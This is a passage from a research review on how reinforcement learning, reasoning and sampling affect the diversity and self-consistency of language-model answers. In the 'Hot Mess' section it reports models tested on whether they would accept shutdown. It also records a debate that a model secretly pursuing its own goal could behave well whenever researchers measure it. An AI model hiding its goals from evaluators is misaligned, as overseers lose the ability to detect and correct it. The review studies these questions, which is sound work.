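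Their main measure, diversity, is the chance that two correct replies contain different solutions. In the worked example, it falls from 37.5% to 7.7%. Because the measure ignores wrong replies, a model can't lower its score just by making fewer mistakes.

The researchers trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, with 384 problems of each kind and five runs per condition. In the 3-billion-parameter model, diversity fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three algorithms on each of five tasks. Before training, this model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way, but after training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

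The number of different correct solutions in eight replies, not counting the first solution, fell by 98–99% in the smallest model and by 42–72% in the two larger models. Even so, the chance of getting at least one correct reply often held steady or improved.

Once a model's replies to a problem stop varying, they provide little training signal. In the smallest model's Python runs, only 1.5% of the groups of replies contained both right and wrong ones, so the other 98.5% had no effect on training. Eight replies to one problem were almost always all different at the start of training and all identical by the end.

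A remedy called replay provides evidence about the cause. It stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training the model on all of them equally. Adding replay to the GRPO variant raised diversity by 13 to 29 percentage points across the three models, and the chance that at least one of eight replies was correct by 28 to 44 points.

The researchers then weighted the stored solutions by how often the model had produced them, instead of equally. In the smallest model, equal weighting produced about 0.32 more solutions per problem in eight replies, with no clear difference in accuracy. The two weightings differed only in whether a solution's frequency affected how much training it received, so the result supports the idea that the feedback loop is a cause of the collapse.

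A KL penalty also preserved variety, but only as much as the starting model had, and it sometimes greatly reduced the success rate. With the strongest penalty, the smallest model kept most of its variety on the ingredient problems and still solved 83% of them within eight tries. On algebra problems, the same penalty reduced the success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

Leading commercial models also show very little variety on these tasks. All seven tested averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, the number of equally common solutions that would give the same diversity. GPT-5.6 Sol colored 128 graphs eight times each. All 1,024 colorings were valid, but two colorings of the same graph were identical 95% of the time. The Python problems have several hundred solutions on average, but 512 replies contained only one to four different solutions. These results can't separate the effect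 of RLVR on repetition from that of earlier training.

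## Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what the base model already favoured?

Reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model already favoured, but it probably does more than that. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually makes a model more reliable on problems that its base model could already solve some of the time. In some experiments it has also led to solutions that the base model almost never produced. This matters for self-agreement because pure sharpening would make a model settle on the answer it already gave most often, whether or not that answer was correct.

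### Many tries favor the base model

The best-known evidence for the sharpening view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). They compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many tries at each problem. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested models on programming and on problems with images.

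The tuned models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The tuned model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Two questions are enough to produce a crossover:

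| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on question 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success on question 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| Average pass@5 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The tuned model gains almost nothing from extra tries, because it nearly always solves question 1 and never solves question 2. The base model solves question 2 in 5% of tries, so its chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The base model overtakes the tuned model at the fifth try. The extra tries help only someone who can check the replies, since a right answer that appears 5% of the time is hard to pick out from the rest.

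Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, one try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

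Most of the improvement with one try came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss with 256 tries came later. At step 150 the tuned model was still ahead on MATH500 with 256 tries, so a model can improve with one try without losing coverage (the share of problems it can solve at least once). Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no crossover in a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still interpret this as sharpening, although by Yue and colleagues' test it is a small expansion.

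Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but the tuned model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely gets right. On these, the model can converge on a wrong answer during training before it has been rewarded for the right one.

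However, a model can sometimes solve a problem without favoring the right answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved every one of them within 64 tries, but on average only 23.5% of its tries were right. It could therefore already produce these answers before training, but it probably didn't favor many of them.

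### Sharpening without training

If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should give similar results. Karan and Du tested this by raising the probability of each whole reply to the fourth power, which differs from lowering the temperature token by token.

Nobody can compute the new probabilities directly, because that would require a sum over every possible reply, so Karan and Du used a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings. The program writes part of a reply, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the version that is more likely under the base model, but sometimes accepts a less likely one so that it doesn't get stuck. It repeats this ten times, then extends the reply by another 192 tokens and goes through the same steps on the longer reply.

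The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single final answer. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science. The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling gave 87% of GRPO's improvement without any training, and low temperature alone gave 67%. Unlike GRPO, power sampling also kept the base model's coverage over many tries, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A faster version, *Power-SMC*, matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

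The method does worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Accuracy was 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. Across all the AIME problems tested, the share of replies without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening can help only if a model's more probable replies also tend to be right.

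Sharpening the distribution over replies can favor a different answer than a majority vote would. Suppose a model reaches the answer 18 through eight different replies, each with a probability of 0.1, and the answer 20 through one reply with a probability of 0.2. A vote would choose 18, which has 80% of the probability. Raising each reply's probability to the fourth power gives 18 a weight of 8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0008 and 20 a weight of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so the share of 18 falls to a third. The chance that two samples agree on the answer also falls, from 68% to 56%. Applying the power to each answer's total probability instead would always keep 18 ahead and never reduce agreement.

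### A formal account of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a computational explanation for how a model can improve without any new information. Calculating the probability of a given reply is easy, but finding the model's most likely reply can be extremely hard. Sharpening does this search in advance and trains the model to give the result directly.

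In their main version, each reply's reward is its log-probability under the base model. With the KL penalty from preference tuning, the optimal model is

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1/3, this is the fourth-power distribution that Karan and Du sample from. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely reply. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives that reply with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

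The difficulty of sharpening depends on how often the base model already produces its most likely reply, y*. The coverage coefficient measures this as the average of 1 ÷ π_base(y*) over prompts, where π_base(y*) is the base model's probability of producing y*. If the most likely reply always has a 1% probability, the coefficient is 100, and it takes about 100 samples to see that reply once. In the worst case, any method that relies only on the base model's samples and their probabilities provably needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Methods that actively explore other replies can sometimes do better.

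The definition does not require the most likely reply to be correct. The theory predicts better answers only where a model assigns higher probability to better replies. Models often do, and in the researchers' tests, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Other methods use a model's agreement with itself as the reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without giving it the correct answers. The model writes 64 replies to a question, a program takes the most common answer as the label, and GRPO rewards the replies that match it.

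Reinforcement learning on the test questions, without their answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% and its average over four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish replies within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average reply shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

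After training, single replies from the 7-billion-parameter model were more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote on every benchmark tested. Sharpening each question separately toward its original majority answer could at most have matched that vote. Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels are recalculated as the model improves. They also found that training on one benchmark improved results on others.

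They also explain how training can work when many of the labels are wrong. At the start, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME problems, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most replies were wrong, and in different ways. Suppose 10% of replies give the right answer, 17% give the most common wrong answer, and 73% give other wrong answers. Rewarding the most common answer still correctly gives zero to that 73%. But it doesn't help the model learn this question, because the right answer also gets zero and only the most common wrong answer earns a reward.

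Low entropy can also serve as a reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that this reward alone improved several models' performance in mathematics and science. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups replies by meaning and minimizes entropy over the groups, so the model can still vary its wording.

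All these rewards can entrench a wrong answer that is already the most common. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right one 40% and another wrong one 10%. Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common still. If this continues, the chance that two samples agree rises from 42% to 100%, while accuracy falls from 40% to zero. If the right answer had started at 50% and the leading wrong one at 40%, the same training would have made the model always right.

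Some experiments find that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model already favoured, and others find that it does more. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that a model trained on majority votes still led the base model by 16.9 points when each had one try per problem, but had fallen 4.9 points behind when each had 32. On 82 problems that the base model had never solved in 32 tries, the rate of the most common wrong answer rose from 22% to 36%.

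In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose and then collapsed after the majority labels had become steadily less accurate. Leaving out the wrong labels stabilized training, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier work in which a model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, so its self-agreement would be perfect. Training on small datasets can prevent such a collapse, according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026).

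### Do lucky answers explain the crossover?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers reached through bad reasoning. The problem grows with k, the number of tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

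A reply counted as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times. By this measure, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

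Wen and colleagues also show why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's replies contain correct reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. The average reward is 0.26. Before rescaling, replies with correct reasoning have an average advantage of 0.64 and the others −0.16, so training favors correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This preference disappears if incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer as often as correct reasoning.

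Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the replies to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution from the base model in five of the six clear cases. They also found a crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible. Lucky answers therefore probably exaggerate the crossover in mathematics, but they can't account for all of it. The judge model could also wrongly reject valid but untidy reasoning, which might be more common in a base model.

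### Problems the base model never solved

The strongest challenge to the sharpening view comes from problems that become solvable only after training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that prolonged training can make such problems solvable. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also acknowledged a loss of coverage as measured by pass@k.

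Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task, because it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to a model trained on much of the internet. The model learned rules for shortening strings of letters one step at a time. The researchers then used GRPO to train it to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding only the correct final letter. Many of the problems were too long to solve step by step within the 256-token limit.

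Before GRPO, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, it reliably solved the hardest problems within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could rewrite "bae" as "a" in a single step that had never appeared in its earlier training. These merged steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a short run would have missed them. GRPO also produced shortcuts in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits.

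The model already had the separate rules, but its training didn't include the merged steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument about long chains of reasoning. If each of 20 steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰). Raising each step to 95% increases that to 36%. Training can therefore make a practically unreachable problem solvable just by improving steps the model could already do.

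Evidence from ordinary language models is more mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but others that had been solvable became unsolvable. These losses increasingly offset the gains, so an overall pass@256 score would hide the new solutions. However, a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per try has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model could probably already solve some of the newly solved problems on rare occasions.

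The same caution applies more strongly to studies with fewer tries. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model learned to solve programming problems it had failed 16 times. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and the trained model did better with two tries than the base model did with 16. That is a large gain, but in Yue and colleagues' work, the base model often needed many more than 16 tries to overtake the trained one.

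The training objective also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a base model with versions trained by GRPO and by a new method, MaxRL. The MaxRL model solved every problem that either of the others solved, plus three more.

Other recent experiments support the sharpening view. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found that training rarely enabled a model to solve types of physics problem that the base model never solved in 64 tries, even with a different reward or more training. *What Broke & Why* found a crossover within 64 tries and calls the result decisive, but its test had only 30 problems.

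How often a model succeeds during training may explain much of the disagreement. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action once enough groups of attempts had included a success with it, and that researchers could calculate the required number before training. If a model solves a problem in 3% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts includes a success 39% of the time. At a success rate of 0.01%, a group includes one only 0.16% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) gives this scarcity of successes as a reason why training rarely extends the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit.

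### Where agreement settles

The two kinds of reward have different effects on self-agreement, depending on what the base model already does:

| Base model's answers | Reward for the majority answer | Reward for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer is most common | Agreement rises on the right answer | Agreement rises on the right answer |
| Wrong answer is most common, right answer appears sometimes | Agreement rises on the wrong answer | Agreement can shift to the right answer |
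| Right answer never appears | Agreement rises on a wrong answer | No direct effect from this question |

Strict sharpening of answers has the effect shown in the middle column. *Steepest Paths First* provides evidence that RLVR can depart from strict sharpening. On 121 problems, the base model's most common answer was wrong, but the right one appeared at least once in 32 samples. One trained variant's accuracy on these problems was 31.2 points higher, and it gave the base model's most common answer 11% of the time, down from 28%. On the 82 problems that the base model had never solved, three trained variants gave its most common answer between 9% and 23% of the time, compared with 22% for the base model. Unlike majority voting, RLVR therefore didn't entrench those wrong answers, although the models could still have settled on other wrong answers.

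A model can also become consistent in a skill that its base model lacked. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the model found new methods during training and kept using them. Most of the merged steps it used by the end had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

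## Are models that reason first steadier, and do they repeat their mistakes?

Writing out reasoning before answering usually makes a model steadier on problems it can work out, such as mathematics, but not on obscure facts. Reasoning models do repeat some of their mistakes, but on questions that take them longer to reason through, a larger share of their error comes from answers that change between tries.

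### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so Faghih and colleagues could test the same models on their reworded questions in both modes. The table shows the mismatch rate in percent with reasoning off, then on.

| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 9.1 → 28.4 |
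| 1.7 billion | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 21.8 → 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 16.3 → 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 16.3 → 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 15.0 → 20.5 |

On the first three benchmarks, reasoning lowered the rate at every size. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning had a lower rate than the 32-billion-parameter model without it, although 1.6% is only two questions out of 127.

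On SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts, the rate rose at four of the six sizes. Reasoning doesn't help much when a model lacks the fact it needs, and with reasoning on, none of the six models got more than about 3% of the reworded questions right. Reasoning did change how often they guessed. The smallest model declined 96% of the questions without reasoning and 46% with it, so inconsistent guesses replaced a consistent "I don't know". The 14-billion-parameter model guessed less often with reasoning, declining 62% of the questions, up from 35%.

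Considerable instability remained even where reasoning helped. With reasoning, the largest model answered 70% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording, up from 44%. But when it got the original wording wrong, its replies to the different wordings still received conflicting labels half the time.

The TruthfulQA runs with and without reasoning also aren't fully comparable, because the runs with reasoning have results for only 226 to 293 questions, compared with 343 to 388 for the runs without it. If the missing questions were harder than average, answers given with reasoning will look steadier than they are.

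Higher accuracy explains some of the improvement, as it did for model size. On GSM8K, two wordings of a question got different labels slightly less than half as often as two randomly chosen replies would, whether reasoning was on (0.43 to 0.49 times as often) or off (0.46 to 0.49). Reasoning therefore made the models more consistent on GSM8K mainly by making them right more often. On TruthfulQA, reasoning lowered this ratio at five of the six model sizes, for example from 0.35 to 0.21 for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the ratio stayed at 0.24 for the largest.

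The GSM8K figures also give some evidence on repeated mistakes. They imply that when the smallest model got two wordings of a question wrong, its two answers differed about 63% of the time without reasoning and 44% with it. For the largest model, reasoning lowered the share from roughly 30% to 20%. The share fell at all six sizes, so reasoning seems to have removed more of the scattered errors than of the repeated ones. The figures for the larger models are very rough because the published rates are rounded. Some of the apparent repeated mistakes may also come from errors in the paraphrases or the answer key, which would make a model that answered correctly look wrong in the same way each time.

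### How different reasoning can reach the same answer

Two replies can differ in nearly every sentence and still end in the same answer. One might use an equation and the other might try numbers, and both will reach the correct answer if neither contains a mistake. Reasoning gives a model many more ways to vary its wording, but also a chance to correct mistakes before answering.

Whether reasoning first helps depends on the kind of mistake. Random slips lead to many different wrong answers, but a model that misreads a question the same way each time will reach the same wrong answer even if it reasons carefully.

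Suppose a model misreads a question in 70% of its replies, always in the same way. Suppose also that reasoning first reduces the share of replies with an arithmetic error from 30% to 5%, and that each error leads to a different number.

| | Right answer | Shared wrong answer | Scattered wrong answers | Two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 21% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| With reasoning | 28.5% | 66.5% | 5% | 52% |

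Reasoning makes this model more accurate and much more consistent, but it also makes the shared mistake more common.

*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) describes repeated mistakes in one of Google's Gemini models. The researchers ran the model three times on questions about things that a video implies but doesn't show. When it was wrong, at least two of the three runs often contained the same misreading, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots. The majority answer scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% from a single ordinary call.

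### Why majority voting now gains less

In 2022, majority voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found much smaller gains with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Loo had a second model read the samples and pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

Taking 20 samples instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. That gain amounted to one question out of 250 and took about 20 times the compute. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and then declined slightly.

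Loo's explanation is that strong models already give nearly identical answers, which leaves little for voting to correct. That is plausible, but Loo measured accuracy and cost, not how often the samples agreed. A small gain can also mean the model had little room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most two points on MATH-500, and it gained 1.6, which removed four-fifths of its errors. The model can't have repeated most of those errors in every sample, unless the second model was correcting them itself. The gain came from at most eight questions, so it is weak evidence about the model's mistakes in general.

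Voting can also fail when the samples disagree and the right answer isn't the most common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models on the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Majority voting made results worse on 56.6% of the questions for one model family and 65.7% for the other.

Someone who knew the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, could have beaten single answers by 14 to 17 points, although that estimate shrank under cross-validation. Using entropy or the agreement between a model's answers to decide when to vote changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 samples. For the weaker model, higher agreement wasn't associated with higher accuracy.

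The benefit of voting is therefore a poor measure of self-agreement. It can be close to zero for a model that is always right, for one that always makes the same mistake, and for one whose answers are scattered.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much of a model's error comes from repeated mistakes and how much from variation. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship program.

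They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers fall from that average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total, after adding up both parts over all the questions:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

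One version of the calculation treats each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the right answer is the first of three options, its list is (1, 0, 0). The error of a single reply is the squared distance between its list and the right answer's list, which is 0 if the reply is right and 2 if it is wrong.

Take a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so that its average answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the first answer is right, bias² is

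0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14

The variance is 1 − Σp², or 0.46, which is also the chance that two samples disagree. The table compares this case with one where the second answer is right.

| | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Variance | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Error | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Error-incoherence | 77% | 29% |

The model agrees with itself equally often in both cases, but its error-incoherence is much higher when its most common answer is right.

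Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error, so it can rise while the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right 40% of the time. Two samples then disagree 48% of the time, and error-incoherence is 40%. For a better model that is right 90% of the time, two samples disagree only 18% of the time, but error-incoherence is 90% because only 10% of the remaining error is systematic.

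### How error-incoherence changes with reasoning length

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The tasks came from GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench (programming tasks from real software projects) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being shut down.

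The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each set, so the variance on those benchmarks reflects both prompt changes and random sampling. The larger commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so their answers could also show uncertainty. The main results use a formula based on the logarithms of these probabilities, but the squared-distance version gave similar patterns.

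For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a task's automatic tests each attempt passed. Two different programs count as the same result if they pass the same tests. Some safety questions had no answer options, so the researchers used embeddings to compare the meanings of the written answers. This comparison measures variance but not bias, since those questions have no single right answer.

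They first sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. At a given reasoning length, error-incoherence was almost the same for all sizes of Qwen3, even though the larger ones were more accurate. Answers to the open-ended safety questions also generally varied more with longer reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every sample.

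Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. On an easy set, a model may get most questions right every time, and the few errors left may be ones it always makes. Its answers may vary more on a hard set because it gets many questions right only some of the time.

To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the replies to each question at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, so the larger share of error from variance suggests that the longer replies also agreed with each other less.

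That comparison still doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes answers less stable. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) points out that, because of how a question is written, a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the options than a short one. A model may also keep reasoning because it is undecided, in which case the instability would cause the extra length.

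The reasoning-budget experiment is better evidence on cause, because the researchers chose the budget. Raising it improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Within a given budget, however, a model's answer is less predictable when it reasons for unusually long. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help by letting models go back and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often it wrote "Wait". They found no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use of the word went with higher error-incoherence.

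### Model size and averaging

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, where the researchers describe the trend as noisy.

As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Variance therefore made up a rising share of the error on those questions, which doesn't mean that the larger models' answers varied more overall.

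On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The paper also reports two other kinds of evidence, but neither measures how often a language model repeats its answers. In one, researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, but they used greedy decoding, and the variance came from different starting points, not repeated tries. The other was a survey of only 15 people, who judged more intelligent animals, humans, organizations and AI models to be less coherent. Coherence meant how well a single set of goals explained an entity's behavior.

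Averaging several samples reduces variance without changing bias. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples from o4-mini on each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples in a group, as theory predicts.

In the earlier example, averaging ten samples would cut the variance from 0.46 to 0.046. If the first answer is right, total error would fall from 0.60 to about 0.19. If the second is right, it would fall only from 1.60 to about 1.19, because the bias of 1.14 remains. Voting keeps only the most common answer, so it would remove the error completely in the first case and raise it to 2 in the second.

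### The dispute over what the results mean

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) disputes this on several grounds in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*.

RobertM objects to the word "incoherence", arguing that readers will take it to mean confused or aimless behavior, which the measure doesn't capture. A model that almost never failed would count as highly incoherent if its variance, though tiny, were larger than its bias, while a broken model that always gave the same output would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the abstract gives too much weight to the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five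 groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologized for parts of a blog post about the research and revised it to clarify that the measure is variance's share of error, not how often a model fails or how consistent its successful attempts are. He calls the measure's relationship with model size complex but maintains that its relationship with task length is extremely robust. He also argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors, which the method would record as bias. RobertM replies that such a model could behave well whenever researchers were measuring it.

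One commenter on RobertM's post considered the main result trivial, since models make more mistakes on complex tasks. But making more mistakes doesn't necessarily increase the share of error that comes from variance. In the example with two possible answers, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so a model that made more mistakes would score lower on it. Another commenter pointed out that random behavior is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. This matters if a researcher scores each move against a single correct one, but not if only the result counts, as on SWE-bench.

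*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result on reasoning length but argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different fixes. This is a reasonable concern for anyone trying to fix a model, because the same score could come from a close decision between two answers or from a mistake in a long calculation.

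### When a model agrees with its own mistakes

A model can also repeat a mistake by approving it when asked to check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models agree with their own work, which is different from giving the same answer twice. A model is asked to produce something with a specified property, then judge whether its output has that property. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers the new question. If it chooses another option, it has contradicted itself.

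They ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. They adjusted each score so that 0 meant chance-level agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement. The results were fairly repeatable. When they ran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the most common result.

They then compared these scores with a collection of physician-confirmed medical mistakes by AI models. More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on a medical exam. In the fitted model, a consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want a model's checks to match its work, but the models whose checks matched best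 were also more prone to known errors.

The association held between models but not within them. If a model was more consistent on one medical concept than on another, that didn't help predict which one it would get wrong more often. With only ten models, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

Much of the association also depended on a single test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this to a common mistake in the medical data, where a model gives broadly sensible advice but leaves out a safety warning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score as consistent on this test and also overlook missing warnings. They acknowledge that they didn't fully separate this tendency from consistency, so the study is stronger evidence against trusting a model's approval of its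 own work than for the idea that consistency causes mistakes.

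## Do agents repeat their own results on long tasks?

Agents repeat their results less reliably than their average scores suggest. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent completed 84% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50% in all three.

### How small differences grow

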